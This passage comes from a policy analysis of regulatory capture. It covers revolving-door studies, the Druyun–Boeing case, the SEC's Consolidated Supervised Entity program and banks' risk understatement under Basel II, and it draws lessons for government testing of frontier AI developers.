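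The SEC and patent results conflict less than they first appear to. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how one examiner treated different firms. The employers' interests also differed, because a law firm that defends companies against the SEC may gain clients when the SEC is aggressive, whereas a patent firm wants its applications approved. The patent office may be the closer comparison for AI testing, since a tester who left for industry would often join a developer, and tough test results directly hurt developers.

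### Bank regulators and complicated rules

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested the idea that officials profit when rules are demanding, which they call "regulatory schooling". They collected the career histories of 34,064 current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site and compared the regulators' job moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement orders each agency issued in each state. Fewer regulators should have left for private employers in strict periods if they won those jobs by being lenient, and more should have left if they were hired for their knowledge of the rules.

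When enforcement was heavy, slightly more people left the regulators and many more joined. Enforcement's link with departures was only about a sixth as strong as its link with arrivals. Lucca and colleagues think that people came to learn the rules and then sold what they had learned.

This is possible, but a banking crisis could produce the same pattern. A crisis leads to more enforcement orders, more hiring by agencies, and more demand from banks for people who know what regulators will ask for. The data don't show whether any official made a rule more complicated to raise her own value, or whether particular officials went easy on particular banks. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and warn against treating it as conclusive.

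Lucca and colleagues' figures on how long regulators stay are more solid. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64 percent of those who started two decades later. People with postgraduate degrees left roughly two years earlier than others, a large difference given that half of all stays lasted six years or less. Federal law makes some officials wait a year before they can take money from a bank they supervised. Lucca and colleagues worry that a longer wait, without better pay or some other compensation, would make it harder to keep skilled people.

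Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied companies that hired former regulators. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, their sample covers executives from 2001 to 2015, and 31 percent of its 994 publicly traded financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator. A company's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry on the day it announced that it was hiring a former regulator.

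Investors might have expected either better management or favors from the agency. In the quarter after the hire, company-specific swings in share price fell by about 7.5 percent of their average size. The companies also reduced their debt relative to their assets, partly by paying lower dividends. Risk didn't fall this way when a company hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it. Shive and Forster think companies often hire former regulators to help them control risk, perhaps because the agency has told them to.

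Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only the penalties that agencies had made public. Lucca and colleagues explain that supervisors usually rely on informal measures with healthy banks and never disclose them. An official could therefore do a bank a favor that never appears in the public record. Shive and Forster conclude only that any exchange of favors "is not flagrant".

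Newer research on senior officials also finds that those who move to industry are stricter. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions and oversee more rules, and more complicated ones, than regulators who don't. They take this as a sign that officials are building their skills and reputation. It could equally mean that officials prefer complicated rules, or that agencies give the hardest jobs to people companies would have wanted to hire anyway.

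The law professor Wentong Zheng notes in *The revolving door* that a growing number of studies find either no clear sign of capture or unusually aggressive enforcement by officials who later leave. He suspects that this toughness may itself be a problem, arguing that such officials may want to enlarge the market for the services they will soon be selling. In AI, this would worry critics like Sacks, because a complicated testing regime would hit startups hardest. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, a 2025 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the revolving door has different effects at different agencies, and the contrast between the SEC and the patent office supports this.

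### People who come from industry

Most of this research is about people leaving government for industry. The usual worry about people entering government from industry is cultural capture, but the hope is that they will know where a company hides its problems.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing home inspectors who had come from the industry and those who hoped to work in it later. They separated three attitudes that people often lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the difficulties of a particular nursing home, and having no taste for tough enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less taste for tough enforcement. Those who hoped for a job in the industry tended instead to identify with it and to sympathize with particular homes.

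These attitudes and the inspectors' career histories explained little about how tough the inspectors actually were with nursing homes, which weakens the case for inferring capture from a résumé. An inspector may feel sorry for a manager she used to work with and still write the critical report, perhaps because her team or supervisor expects it. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time, so a regulator may lose its best enforcers even if moving between government and industry corrupts nobody.

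deHaan and colleagues also found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't. Their sample for this comparison was small, with only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, so it might have missed a modest effect. Makkai and Braithwaite reject bans on hiring from industry. They regard capture as something that depends on the situation an official is in, and they want remedies aimed at the situation.

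### The Pentagon and its contractors

Counting the people who move is much easier than finding out what they did for their new employers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that 52 large contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and procurement officials of the Defense Department in 2006, all of whom had left the department since 2001. GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen.

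GAO repeated the count in 2021 and found 1,718 such officials at 14 large contractors in 2019. The two totals don't show whether the practice had grown, because the later report covered far fewer companies. Neither report measured whether the officials had given better terms to the companies that later hired them.

In *The value of the revolving door* (2014), the economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied how stock prices responded to the moves of people whom six administrations had appointed to Senate-confirmed Pentagon posts. When news broke that a company's executive was going to the Pentagon, the company's shares did better than overall market movements would have predicted, while those of close competitors didn't. Companies that hired former appointees also gained. Investors evidently expected to profit from these connections, but they might have been counting on favors,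 knowledge of what the Pentagon wanted to buy, or both.

The case of Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official at the Air Force, shows an exchange of favors with a contractor. In 2000 she asked Boeing to find jobs for her daughter and her daughter's future husband, and Boeing hired them both. In 2002 she was in charge of negotiating a deal worth more than $20 billion for the Air Force to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing.

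That September Druyun's daughter wrote to Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to say that her mother planned to retire and might like to work for the company. Druyun met Sears in October and discussed a job while she was still responsible for the tankers. She withdrew from Boeing matters only in November. In January 2003 she joined Boeing as a deputy general manager in its missile defense business, at a salary of $250,000.

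Boeing fired Druyun and Sears in November 2003, after an internal investigation. When Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004, she insisted that the Boeing job had not affected her decisions. She changed her account after failing a lie detector test. In a statement to the court that October, she admitted agreeing to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted that Boeing's treatment of her relatives had influenced earlier decisions, including the choice of Boeing for a $4 billion aircraft upgrade in 2001. The judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, and Congress stopped the tanker lease.

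One criminal case can't show how common such deals are. But a rule about future jobs would have missed Druyun's earlier obligation to Boeing, which had given her relatives jobs two years before she discussed working there herself. A rule against job talks already applied to her, and she broke it.

Prosecutors could prove the case because Druyun and Boeing had met and had put things in writing. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that whistleblower protection and close scrutiny can deter bribes, which need an explicit agreement, but not leniency that relies on an industry's habit of hiring friendly officials. If Druyun had been generous to Boeing and simply waited for a job offer, the price she negotiated for the tankers might have looked like poor negotiating.

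### Moves into government in AI

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The same month he picked Sriram Krishnan, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior policy adviser on AI. Both had worked with technology startups for years, and both might expect to do so again. Researchers could use their appointments to test whether officials bring the industry's outlook with them and whether they favor companies they may later profit from. This would require comparing the policies the two men supported with the interests of the companies their old firms had invested in.

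Sacks's long quarrel with Anthropic shows that experience in the industry doesn't make an official friendly to every company in it. A venture capitalist might favor startups over the largest developers, or his own portfolio companies over everyone else's. But advisers rarely make a decision alone, and nobody outside the White House can see how much of a policy came from them.

The testing centers recruit from the developers. In 2024 the American center appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had run OpenAI's research on making language models follow human intentions. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed from CAISI after four days, came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

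These appointments would test whether former insiders are gentler with their old employers or better at finding what those companies hide. A former OpenAI researcher knows how the company trains its models and which shortcuts its staff might take, but may also have friends there or own shares in it. If insiders are gentler, they should report fewer serious flaws in their old company's models than colleagues who review the same models but never worked there. If their knowledge helps, they should report more.

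Excluding such people would be a serious loss in either case, because very few researchers have worked on the most capable models outside the companies that build them, and governments pay much less than those companies do. A center could let a former OpenAI employee lead tests of Google's models and advise on OpenAI's, while somebody else signs the report on OpenAI. This would keep most of the expertise and remove the most obvious conflict, though it would be hard to arrange at a center as small as the American one.

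### Moves from government to the developers

Dean Ball, who proposed in 2025 that the government regulate large AI developers as whole companies, joined OpenAI in July 2026. He had been a senior White House AI adviser and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to The Next Web (2026). He now leads a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of frontier AI, its effect on jobs, and how developers, governments and society should deal with each other. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government.

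If officials do favors for future employers, the parts of the Action Plan that Ball wrote should have suited OpenAI better than its competitors. If they instead build up skills that employers want, OpenAI hired him for his knowledge of policy. We can't tell which from the hire alone, since it fits both explanations. His record of criticism makes the job look less like a reward, but a company might also value a critic because people in Washington trust him.

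OpenAI also hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, to lead its outreach to government. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks*, she was chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and later worked for Senator Tim Kaine. She held those posts years before there was any frontier AI policy, so her hire can't show whether officials favor companies that might later hire them. It is more relevant to whether companies pay for connections. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that research on lobbyists has found that past relationships matter more than future jobs.

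Anthropic has hired from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reports that a policy official from that term joined the company's board and that the company uses lobbying firms with ties to each party. Anthropic had earlier hired several former Biden staff members, which two people told The Information had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. Anthropic then decided to hire a Republican, but called off the hire and instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

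If those two people are right, hiring former officials made part of the current government less friendly to the company. The usual predictions don't cover this because they treat the agency as a single body that a former colleague can help or mislead. Where officials change with the president, hires that win a company goodwill from one administration may make the next one suspicious. A company may also hire from the opposition as insurance against a change of administration.

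The Revolving Door Project, Jeff Hauser's campaign group, has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry, 22 of them at OpenAI. Like GAO's figures for the Pentagon, the list shows how common these moves are but not what the officials decided before they left. To use it as evidence of favors, a researcher would have to compare their decisions with those of colleagues who didn't join an AI company.

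### Why no study has measured the effect in AI

No published study appears to have measured whether moves between government and AI companies change an overseer's decisions. Wei and colleagues asked experts for their opinions, and Birhane and colleagues counted news reports of the revolving door. Neither had a record of individual decisions like the one the patent office provided.

There are also far too few evaluations to detect favoritism. CAISI had completed just over 40 by May 2026. Suppose that each had ended in a simple pass or fail, that 63 percent of models passed, as with patents, and that ten of the 40 evaluations were done by people who later joined the developer. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 percentage points between those ten and the other 30. The favoritism at the patent office was between 8.5 and 11.9 points, so an effect of that size could not be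 distinguished from chance. To detect a 10-point gap reliably, researchers would need roughly 700 evaluations, half of them by people with a tie to the developer.

A team carries out a real evaluation and writes a long report, which is often secret. It might be better to give the same model to two evaluators, one with ties to the developer and one without, and count the serious flaws each finds. Differences between models then couldn't explain the result, and a few dozen such pairs could reveal a large difference between the two groups of evaluators, though probably not a small one. The centers would have to record who tested each model, where those people had worked before, and where they went next.

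## What happened when the SEC supervised investment banks through their own risk models

An official with no ties to a company may still have to rely on the company's estimate of its own risk. Some financial regulators base a firm's legal requirements on its internal model, the firm's own method of estimating its risks. The SEC did this with the five largest American investment banks from 2004 to 2008. By late September 2008, one was bankrupt, two had found buyers, and the last two were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

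### A voluntary bargain

The SEC had long regulated broker-dealers, the companies that trade securities for customers and for themselves. An investment bank also had a parent company and many other affiliates, and no US law made anyone responsible for supervising the whole group. This became a problem when the European Union demanded proof that a US regulator did so. Without that proof, the banks faced significant restrictions on their European business, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), known as report 446-A.

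In 2004 the SEC offered a solution, the Consolidated Supervised Entity program. A bank that volunteered had to let the SEC examine the whole group's books, report regularly on its finances, and keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the standard formula. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

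About 13 SEC employees, in teams of three, monitored the five banks, and another seven carried out inspections. Each parent company had to warn the SEC if its capital was likely to fall below 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A broker-dealer had to warn the SEC if its capital, before deductions for risk, fell below $5 billion.

### What value at risk leaves out

The standard formula measures net capital, roughly what a broker-dealer could quickly turn into cash to pay its customers and creditors. Securities can lose value before the firm sells them, so the firm deducts a fixed percentage of each type's value. Banks in the program instead based this deduction on value at risk, the loss that a firm expects not to exceed, with a given probability, over a given period.

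Suppose a bank holds $100 million of government bonds and $100 million of mortgage securities. On 99 days out of 100, neither holding loses more than $1 million. On the other day, the bonds lose $2 million and the mortgage securities lose $40 million. The one-day 99 percent value at risk is $1 million for each holding, because it does not include the size of the loss on the worst day.

If the fixed deductions were 3 percent for the bonds and 15 percent for the mortgage securities, the bank would have to deduct $3 million and $15 million. If the deduction were instead three times the value at risk, it would be $3 million for each. The bank would then need $12 million less capital to hold the mortgage securities, even though they were just as risky as before.

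The bank also has to estimate the odds, usually from past prices. If house prices rose throughout the period it studied, the $40 million loss may not appear in its data. A one-day figure is little help if buyers disappear and the bank needs three months to sell.

The SEC knew that value at risk had limits. Its managers told the Inspector General that they had made the banks add fixed-percentage deductions, which came to a multiple of the value-at-risk charge. They also required a full deduction for some hard-to-sell assets. These deductions helped only if officials recognized which assets' risks the models measured incorrectly.

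### What SEC staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns collapsed in the week of March 10, 2008. As rumors spread about its finances, lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase then bought the bank with support from the Federal Reserve. Bear Stearns met every capital and liquidity requirement of the program until it collapsed, according to its own figures.

The bank stayed above the warning level with assets of about 33 times its shareholders' equity. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in capital and $330 billion in assets. If those assets count as only $80 billion after weighting for risk, its capital ratio is 12.5 percent, well above the warning level. The program had no separate limit on leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, that applied regardless of the models' estimates.

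Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, to investigate. Kotz, with help from the economist Albert Kyle, found that SEC staff had noticed several of the dangers.

| What SEC staff knew | What they did, according to the Inspector General |
|---|---|
| Bear Stearns had been building up mortgage securities for years and had exceeded its own limits | Made no effort to limit them |
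| Its leverage was high | Did not require the bank to reduce it |
| Its risk managers were short-staffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities | Missed chances to press the bank to fix this |
| In 2006 one of its subsidiaries ran into the kinds of trouble that later became the subprime mortgage crisis | Did not push the bank to plan for a subprime collapse or reduce its exposure |

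The bank's value-at-risk figures were a poor guide even to its own traders' beliefs. Kyle concluded that traders probably used different models from those the risk managers checked, and that the bank used its value-at-risk figures more to report to regulators than to manage risk. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders. A review of the mortgage models should have taken place before February 2007 but was still unfinished when the bank collapsed.

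The SEC was supposed to inspect each bank before letting it use its own models to calculate capital. It approved four of the five banks before finishing the inspections. In two cases the bank hadn't yet answered the inspectors' list of deficiencies. The SEC approved Bear Stearns in November 2005, before the inspectors had sent their formal letter.

The program's rules also required outside auditors to report on each bank's system for controlling risk. SEC staff let the banks' internal auditors do this work instead, apparently without the authority to allow this.

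In March 2007 the SEC moved responsibility for inspections from one office to another. Each office thought the other was responsible for following up on the old office's findings. Eighteen months later, the new office hadn't completed any inspections. This looks more like poor administration than favoritism.

### The SEC's objections and the end of the program

The Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the program, called the report "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kotz's team had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone in charge at Bear Stearns, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and relied on informal notes that did not record all of the staff's work. The division said that Bear Stearns had responded to its concerns about the models and completed some of the missing reviews.

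The division also argued that the bank had run out of cash, not capital. The 10 percent level only triggered a warning, and international standards had not required banks to prepare for losing access to loans backed by good collateral. The division compared its requirements to a ten-foot levee facing a fifteen-foot storm surge, where world standards demanded only eight feet.

Kotz replied that his staff had spoken to the division's managers every week for five months, had shown them two drafts, and had dropped one finding. The division never answered two sets of follow-up questions. Despite its objections, the division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. Its strongest objection concerns the cause of the collapse, which the report never claimed to establish. The objections do less to explain why the division's staff let the bank keep using models in which they had seen weaknesses.

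SEC chairman Christopher Cox welcomed the report and blamed the program's design. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (Cox 2008), he said recent months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". Banks could leave the program at any time, which weakened the SEC's mandate, and no law gave the agency explicit authority over their parent companies. Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008, by which time it had no independent investment banks left to supervise.

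### Did the 2004 rule lift a limit on leverage?

According to a popular account of the crisis, the SEC limited these banks to $12 of debt for every $1 of capital until the 2004 rule removed the limit, and their leverage then soared. Lee Pickard, a senior SEC official in the 1970s who helped draft the original capital rule, gave an early version of this account. The New York Sun reported his claim that the change led to the failure of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch.

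The 12-to-1 limit did not apply to these banks. As the division explained to Kotz, the limit was part of one of two methods a broker-dealer could use to calculate its minimum capital. The large firms used the other method, which had been in the rule since 1975 and required net capital of at least 2 percent of certain sums, mainly what customers owed the firm. The popular account also uses two different ratios. The 12-to-1 limit was on a broker-dealer's debts relative to its net capital, while the 33-to-1 figure is the whole group's assets relative to its equity.

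Erik Sirri, who ran the division during the crisis, rejected the claim in a speech in April 2009. RealClearMarkets' *The Foul Deed of the SEC in 2004* (2011) reports that the speech and a Government Accountability Office study both showed no material change to the banks' capital requirements in 2004. The economist Andrew Lo traced the error to Pickard in *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), a review of 21 books, and noted that well-known legal scholars and economists had repeated it as fact.

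James Kwak, the law professor who described cultural capture, accepted most of this correction in The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012). He agreed that the permitted ratio hadn't changed and that net capital was what mattered. But he pointed out that the rule changed how the banks calculated net capital. If a bank's model shrinks the deduction for a risky asset, the bank can hold more of that asset without breaking any limit.

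An opinion article in American Banker argues that this happened, and that the old deductions would have made it harder for the banks to build up assets they later couldn't sell. Pickard told Multinational Monitor that roughly 5,000 broker-dealers had stayed under the old rule and were apparently surviving the crisis. But most were far smaller and in a different business, so their survival is weak evidence. A better test would be to recalculate the five banks' net capital for 2007 with the old deductions and see how much they would have had to sell.

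### How much of the failure was capture?

The law professor John Coffee (2009) came close to describing capture in his Senate testimony. He said the program let the banks decide how much capital they needed by designing their own models, and that the SEC deferred to those models. In his view, this amounted to self-regulation.

The banks wanted the program, but partly because of European law, which gave the SEC a good reason to create it. The report recommended an ethics manual because the staff worked so closely with the banks, but it described no bribe, job offer or other favor.

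Some of the failure came from a mistake that regulators and banks both made. Sirri said that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized securities firm, according to ThinkAdvisor (2009). Cox wrote that bank risk models throughout the United States had left out a total collapse of the mortgage market. This helps explain why the SEC set the wrong requirements. But Bear Stearns was more realistic than the SEC on at least one point. The SEC's test assumed that secured loans would always be available, while from November 2006 the bank was arranging secured loans that lenders would be committed to provide in a crisis.

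Thin staffing probably explains some of the missing inspections, since 20 people could hardly recheck the models of five global banks. But it is a poor explanation for why the SEC did not act on dangers its staff had already found.

The SEC's weak powers are a better explanation, but officials disagreed about how weak those powers were. Cox said the SEC lacked explicit authority over the parent companies. The division told Kotz that it had always believed it could make them raise capital or shrink, and that it had told banks in the program to reduce other concentrated risks. We could blame the lack of power if the division had asked Bear Stearns to cut its mortgage holdings and the bank had refused. But Kyle found no evidence that the staff had pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008.

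The division wrote that its role was to check whether Bear Stearns measured and controlled its risks properly, not to dictate its business strategy. This may have been a sincere view of a regulator's job, or the kind of deference that Kwak calls cultural capture. The banks' freedom to leave also gave officials a reason to avoid a fight, even if no bank ever threatened to go. Outsiders have trouble judging between these explanations, partly because Kotz deleted 136 references from the public version of his report at the agency's request, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in *Grassley* (Calculated Risk, 2008).

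The record therefore supports the charge that the SEC deferred too much to the banks. There are some signs of capture, but no proof that the banks' influence caused the deference. It is also unclear whether the program was worse than having none. Without it, nobody would have supervised the parent companies, but the broker-dealers would have kept their fixed deductions. Giving up those deductions in exchange for supervision would have been justified only if the SEC had acted on what it learned about the parent companies.

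### Clayton's comparison with finance

Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force compared AI with finance, telling The Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC had worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista. He may have been thinking of other programs. This section describes the one in which the SEC let its largest investment banks rely on their own models.

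An AI developer's estimate of its own risks is likely to be less reliable than a bank's. Banks misjudged mortgages even with years of market prices, and nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by frontier AI. A developer could truthfully report that its model passed 99 percent of safety tests, but that figure wouldn't measure how much damage the failures in the other 1 percent could cause.

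Working with developers on risk models could still be useful if officials can require tests the developers didn't propose. Kotz similarly urged the SEC to be more skeptical of the banks' models and to help them develop new disaster scenarios. Officials would also have to finish reviewing a developer's method before relying on it, and be able to act on any faults they found. The White House Accord gives them no such power, and a company can leave it as easily as the banks could have left the SEC's program.

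A fixed limit could give some protection when a company's risk model is wrong. It could be a cap on leverage for a bank, or a ban on giving a new AI model internet access before outsiders have tested it, however safe the developer thinks it is. The SEC's managers objected that leverage caps treat every dollar of assets as equally risky and encourage banks to move risks off their books. A fixed rule for AI would have similar faults, since it would delay some harmless models and developers would look for ways around it.

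## Did banks under Basel II understate risk when their own estimates set their capital?

The SEC's program covered only five investment banks, so its failure could have been one agency's mistake. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank rules, let banks in many countries use their own risk estimates for ordinary loans. Researchers could compare these banks with one another and sometimes count how many of these loans went bad.

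### From an estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Under Basel I, the 1988 agreement, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Basel II added an internal ratings-based approach, which lets banks that meet certain conditions use their own measures of credit risk as the main inputs to the capital calculation (Basel Committee, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, 2005).

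In the simpler version, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. For a loan to a company, before an adjustment for the loan's length, the formula is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

K is the required capital as a share of the exposure, which is the amount the borrower would owe at default. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the exposure the bank would then lose. R, the correlation, measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the same economy. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and G reverses N, so G(0.999) is about 3.09. The number e is about 2.718. (The official formula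 for R has another term, too small to matter.)

The formula describes a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The part that begins with N is the share of borrowers with a given PD who would default in such a year. Multiplying it by LGD gives the bank's loss. The formula then subtracts the average yearly loss, or expected loss, because the Basel Committee deals with that separately.

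| | Estimated PD of 1% | Estimated PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Share of such borrowers that default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year if LGD is 45% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Average yearly loss, which the formula subtracts | 0.45% | 0.225% |
| Required capital before the adjustment for length | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Required capital for a loan with 2.5 years to run | 7.4% | 5.6% |

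Halving the estimate frees about $1.7 million of capital on a $100 million loan, before the adjustment for the loan's maturity. The capital that supported $10 billion of such loans can then support about $14 billion, even though the borrowers are no safer.

A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. Among 200 such borrowers, the bank should expect two defaults a year if the true probability is 1 percent, and one if it is 0.5 percent. But even if 0.5 percent is right and defaults are independent, two or more borrowers will default in about one year out of four.

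### Reported risk fell, but defaults did not

Average reported risk fell when banks began to use their own models. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They divided each bank's risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more, by its total assets. After regulators approved a bank's models, this ratio fell by 0.029, from an average of 0.515 to about 0.486. This raised the average bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57 to 11.21 percent without any new capital.

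The fall alone doesn't show that banks understated risk, because Basel I may have required too much capital for safe loans, or banks may have moved into safer lending. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the type of loan, the average fall was no longer statistically significant. But few banks reported this detail, so the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations.

A more revealing test is whether the loans that banks rated as safe defaulted less often. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) ran this test in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using German data on individual loans. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, banks therefore used their own models for some portfolios and the standard approach, which did not depend on their estimates, for those still awaiting approval.

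In an earlier brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Behn and colleagues found that banks reported lower default probabilities for the portfolios under their own models, but that these loans defaulted more often and caused larger losses. This was true every year until the data ended in 2012. Banks might have switched their riskier portfolios to these models first, which could explain the extra defaults but not the lower estimates.

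The researchers also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. The reported default probability was still lower when it helped to set the bank's capital. A firm that can't pay one lender usually can't pay the others, so the estimates should have been about the same.

### Banks short of capital reported less risk

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether banks' risk estimates were related to how much capital the banks needed. If banks had simply disagreed about risk, the two should have had little to do with each other. The study used large loans that several banks made together, because US regulators collect each bank's default estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median for the same loans, and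 another's averaged 69 percent above it.

Banks with less capital tended to give lower default estimates. If a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates averaged 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the estimate for a typical loan. The link was stronger for large loans and risky borrowers, where a bank has more to gain from understating risk. It was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos saw the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself at other times, so lasting differences in banks' appetite for risk can't explain it.

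Their study compared banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet officially set their capital. The 2018 published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, again reports lower risk estimates from banks with less capital.

Trading losses allow a much faster check, because a bank learns every day whether it lost more than the value at risk it had reported. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that reports its 99 percent value at risk correctly should lose more than that amount on one trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but the banks were too cautious in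 the calm years from 2002 to 2006, when their losses exceeded the reported figure only 0.09 times a quarter, and far too optimistic in the crisis from 2007 to 2009, when this happened 1.52 times a quarter.

When a bank's equity was one standard deviation below its usual level, it had 1.17 more of these excess losses in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank at once. But a bank that did not foresee the crisis might have lost capital and had a bad model at the same time, without intending to mislead.

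To separate the effect of incentives from that of bad models, they used a feature of the Basel rules. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year faces no penalty. The fifth brings closer scrutiny and can raise the bank's capital requirement, which keeps rising until the tenth. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to avoid another excess loss when it has four than when it has five, because much of the penalty comes with the fifth. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just below it, though the quality of their models should have been similar. Most banks had no excess losses in most quarters, so the comparison probably depends on few observations, and the exact ratio may not be reliable.

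Mariathasan and Merrouche found a similar pattern among banks that failed or needed a rescue between 2007 and 2010. Reported risk rose before the collapse at banks that had not yet adopted their own models, as it should have. It didn't rise at banks that had adopted them, and it fell at those that were also short of capital.

### Deliberate understatement, honest error or weak supervision?

Honest error explains some of this. In a Federal Reserve comparison, nine banks gave quite different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few erred consistently in one direction. Before 2007, many banks also misjudged the risk of a crisis. But honest errors shouldn't favor a bank more when it is short of capital.

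The interest rates on German loans suggest that banks knew more than they reported. When banks used their own models to set the capital for a loan, they charged higher rates than on other loans, even to the same firm, while reporting a lower chance of default. Differences in the loans' length or collateral might explain some of this. In the American data, default estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in their loans' interest rates than other banks' estimates did. Their lending staff may have set rates using information that was not in the estimates.

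A bank could understate its risk without fabricating data, by choosing which years to include. Suppose it estimates a default probability of 0.5 percent from eight good years and 1 percent when it includes a recession. It might be able to defend either estimate, but the lower one requires less capital. Begley and colleagues found signs of such choices in banks' reported value at risk, which responded less to past market swings when banks had less equity. However, none of these researchers saw the discussions in which banks chose their models. Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that they could not completely rule out explanations other than manipulation.

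Weak supervision made understatement easier. In Mariathasan and Merrouche's data, reported risk fell less in countries with stronger external auditing, measured partly by whether the law made auditors report a bank's misconduct to the supervisor. Reported risk fell more where a supervisor oversaw many banks that used their own models. Both results suggest that supervisors lacked the means to check the models properly. The German supervisors approved a model only once they trusted it, but the estimates were still too low. Plosser and Santos add that the rules set no specific penalty for a loan model that performed badly.

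Some supervisors might have been unwilling to object even when they could, as people who fear cultural capture would expect. The four studies can't test this, because they don't record how individual officials dealt with banks. The banks' influence is easier to see earlier, when the Basel Committee was writing the rules. Banks lobbied then for lower capital requirements, according to Mariathasan and Merrouche, although the committee also wanted lower requirements to reward better risk management.

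This evidence fits information capture better than other forms of capture, since supervisors relied on figures from banks that gained by making them low. The public seems to have lost, because Behn and colleagues concluded in their brief that the reform had increased banks' overall credit risk. The reform also favored large banks, much as critics fear AI safety rules will favor large developers. Only the larger German banks adopted the models, because complying was expensive, and they increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the old approach.

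### Fixed weights and the output floor

Supporters of internal models reply that fixed weights distort lending too. Suppose a bank lends $100 million for 2.5 years to a company with a 0.1 percent chance of default, and the same amount to one with a 5 percent chance. Basel I required $8 million of capital for each loan. If the bank reports those risks honestly and would lose 45 percent of each loan in a default, the Basel II formula requires about $2.4 million for the first and $12 million for the second. Under the fixed rule, the bank has a reason to drop the safe borrower, who pays little interest, and keep the risky one, which raises its risk without raising its capital requirement.

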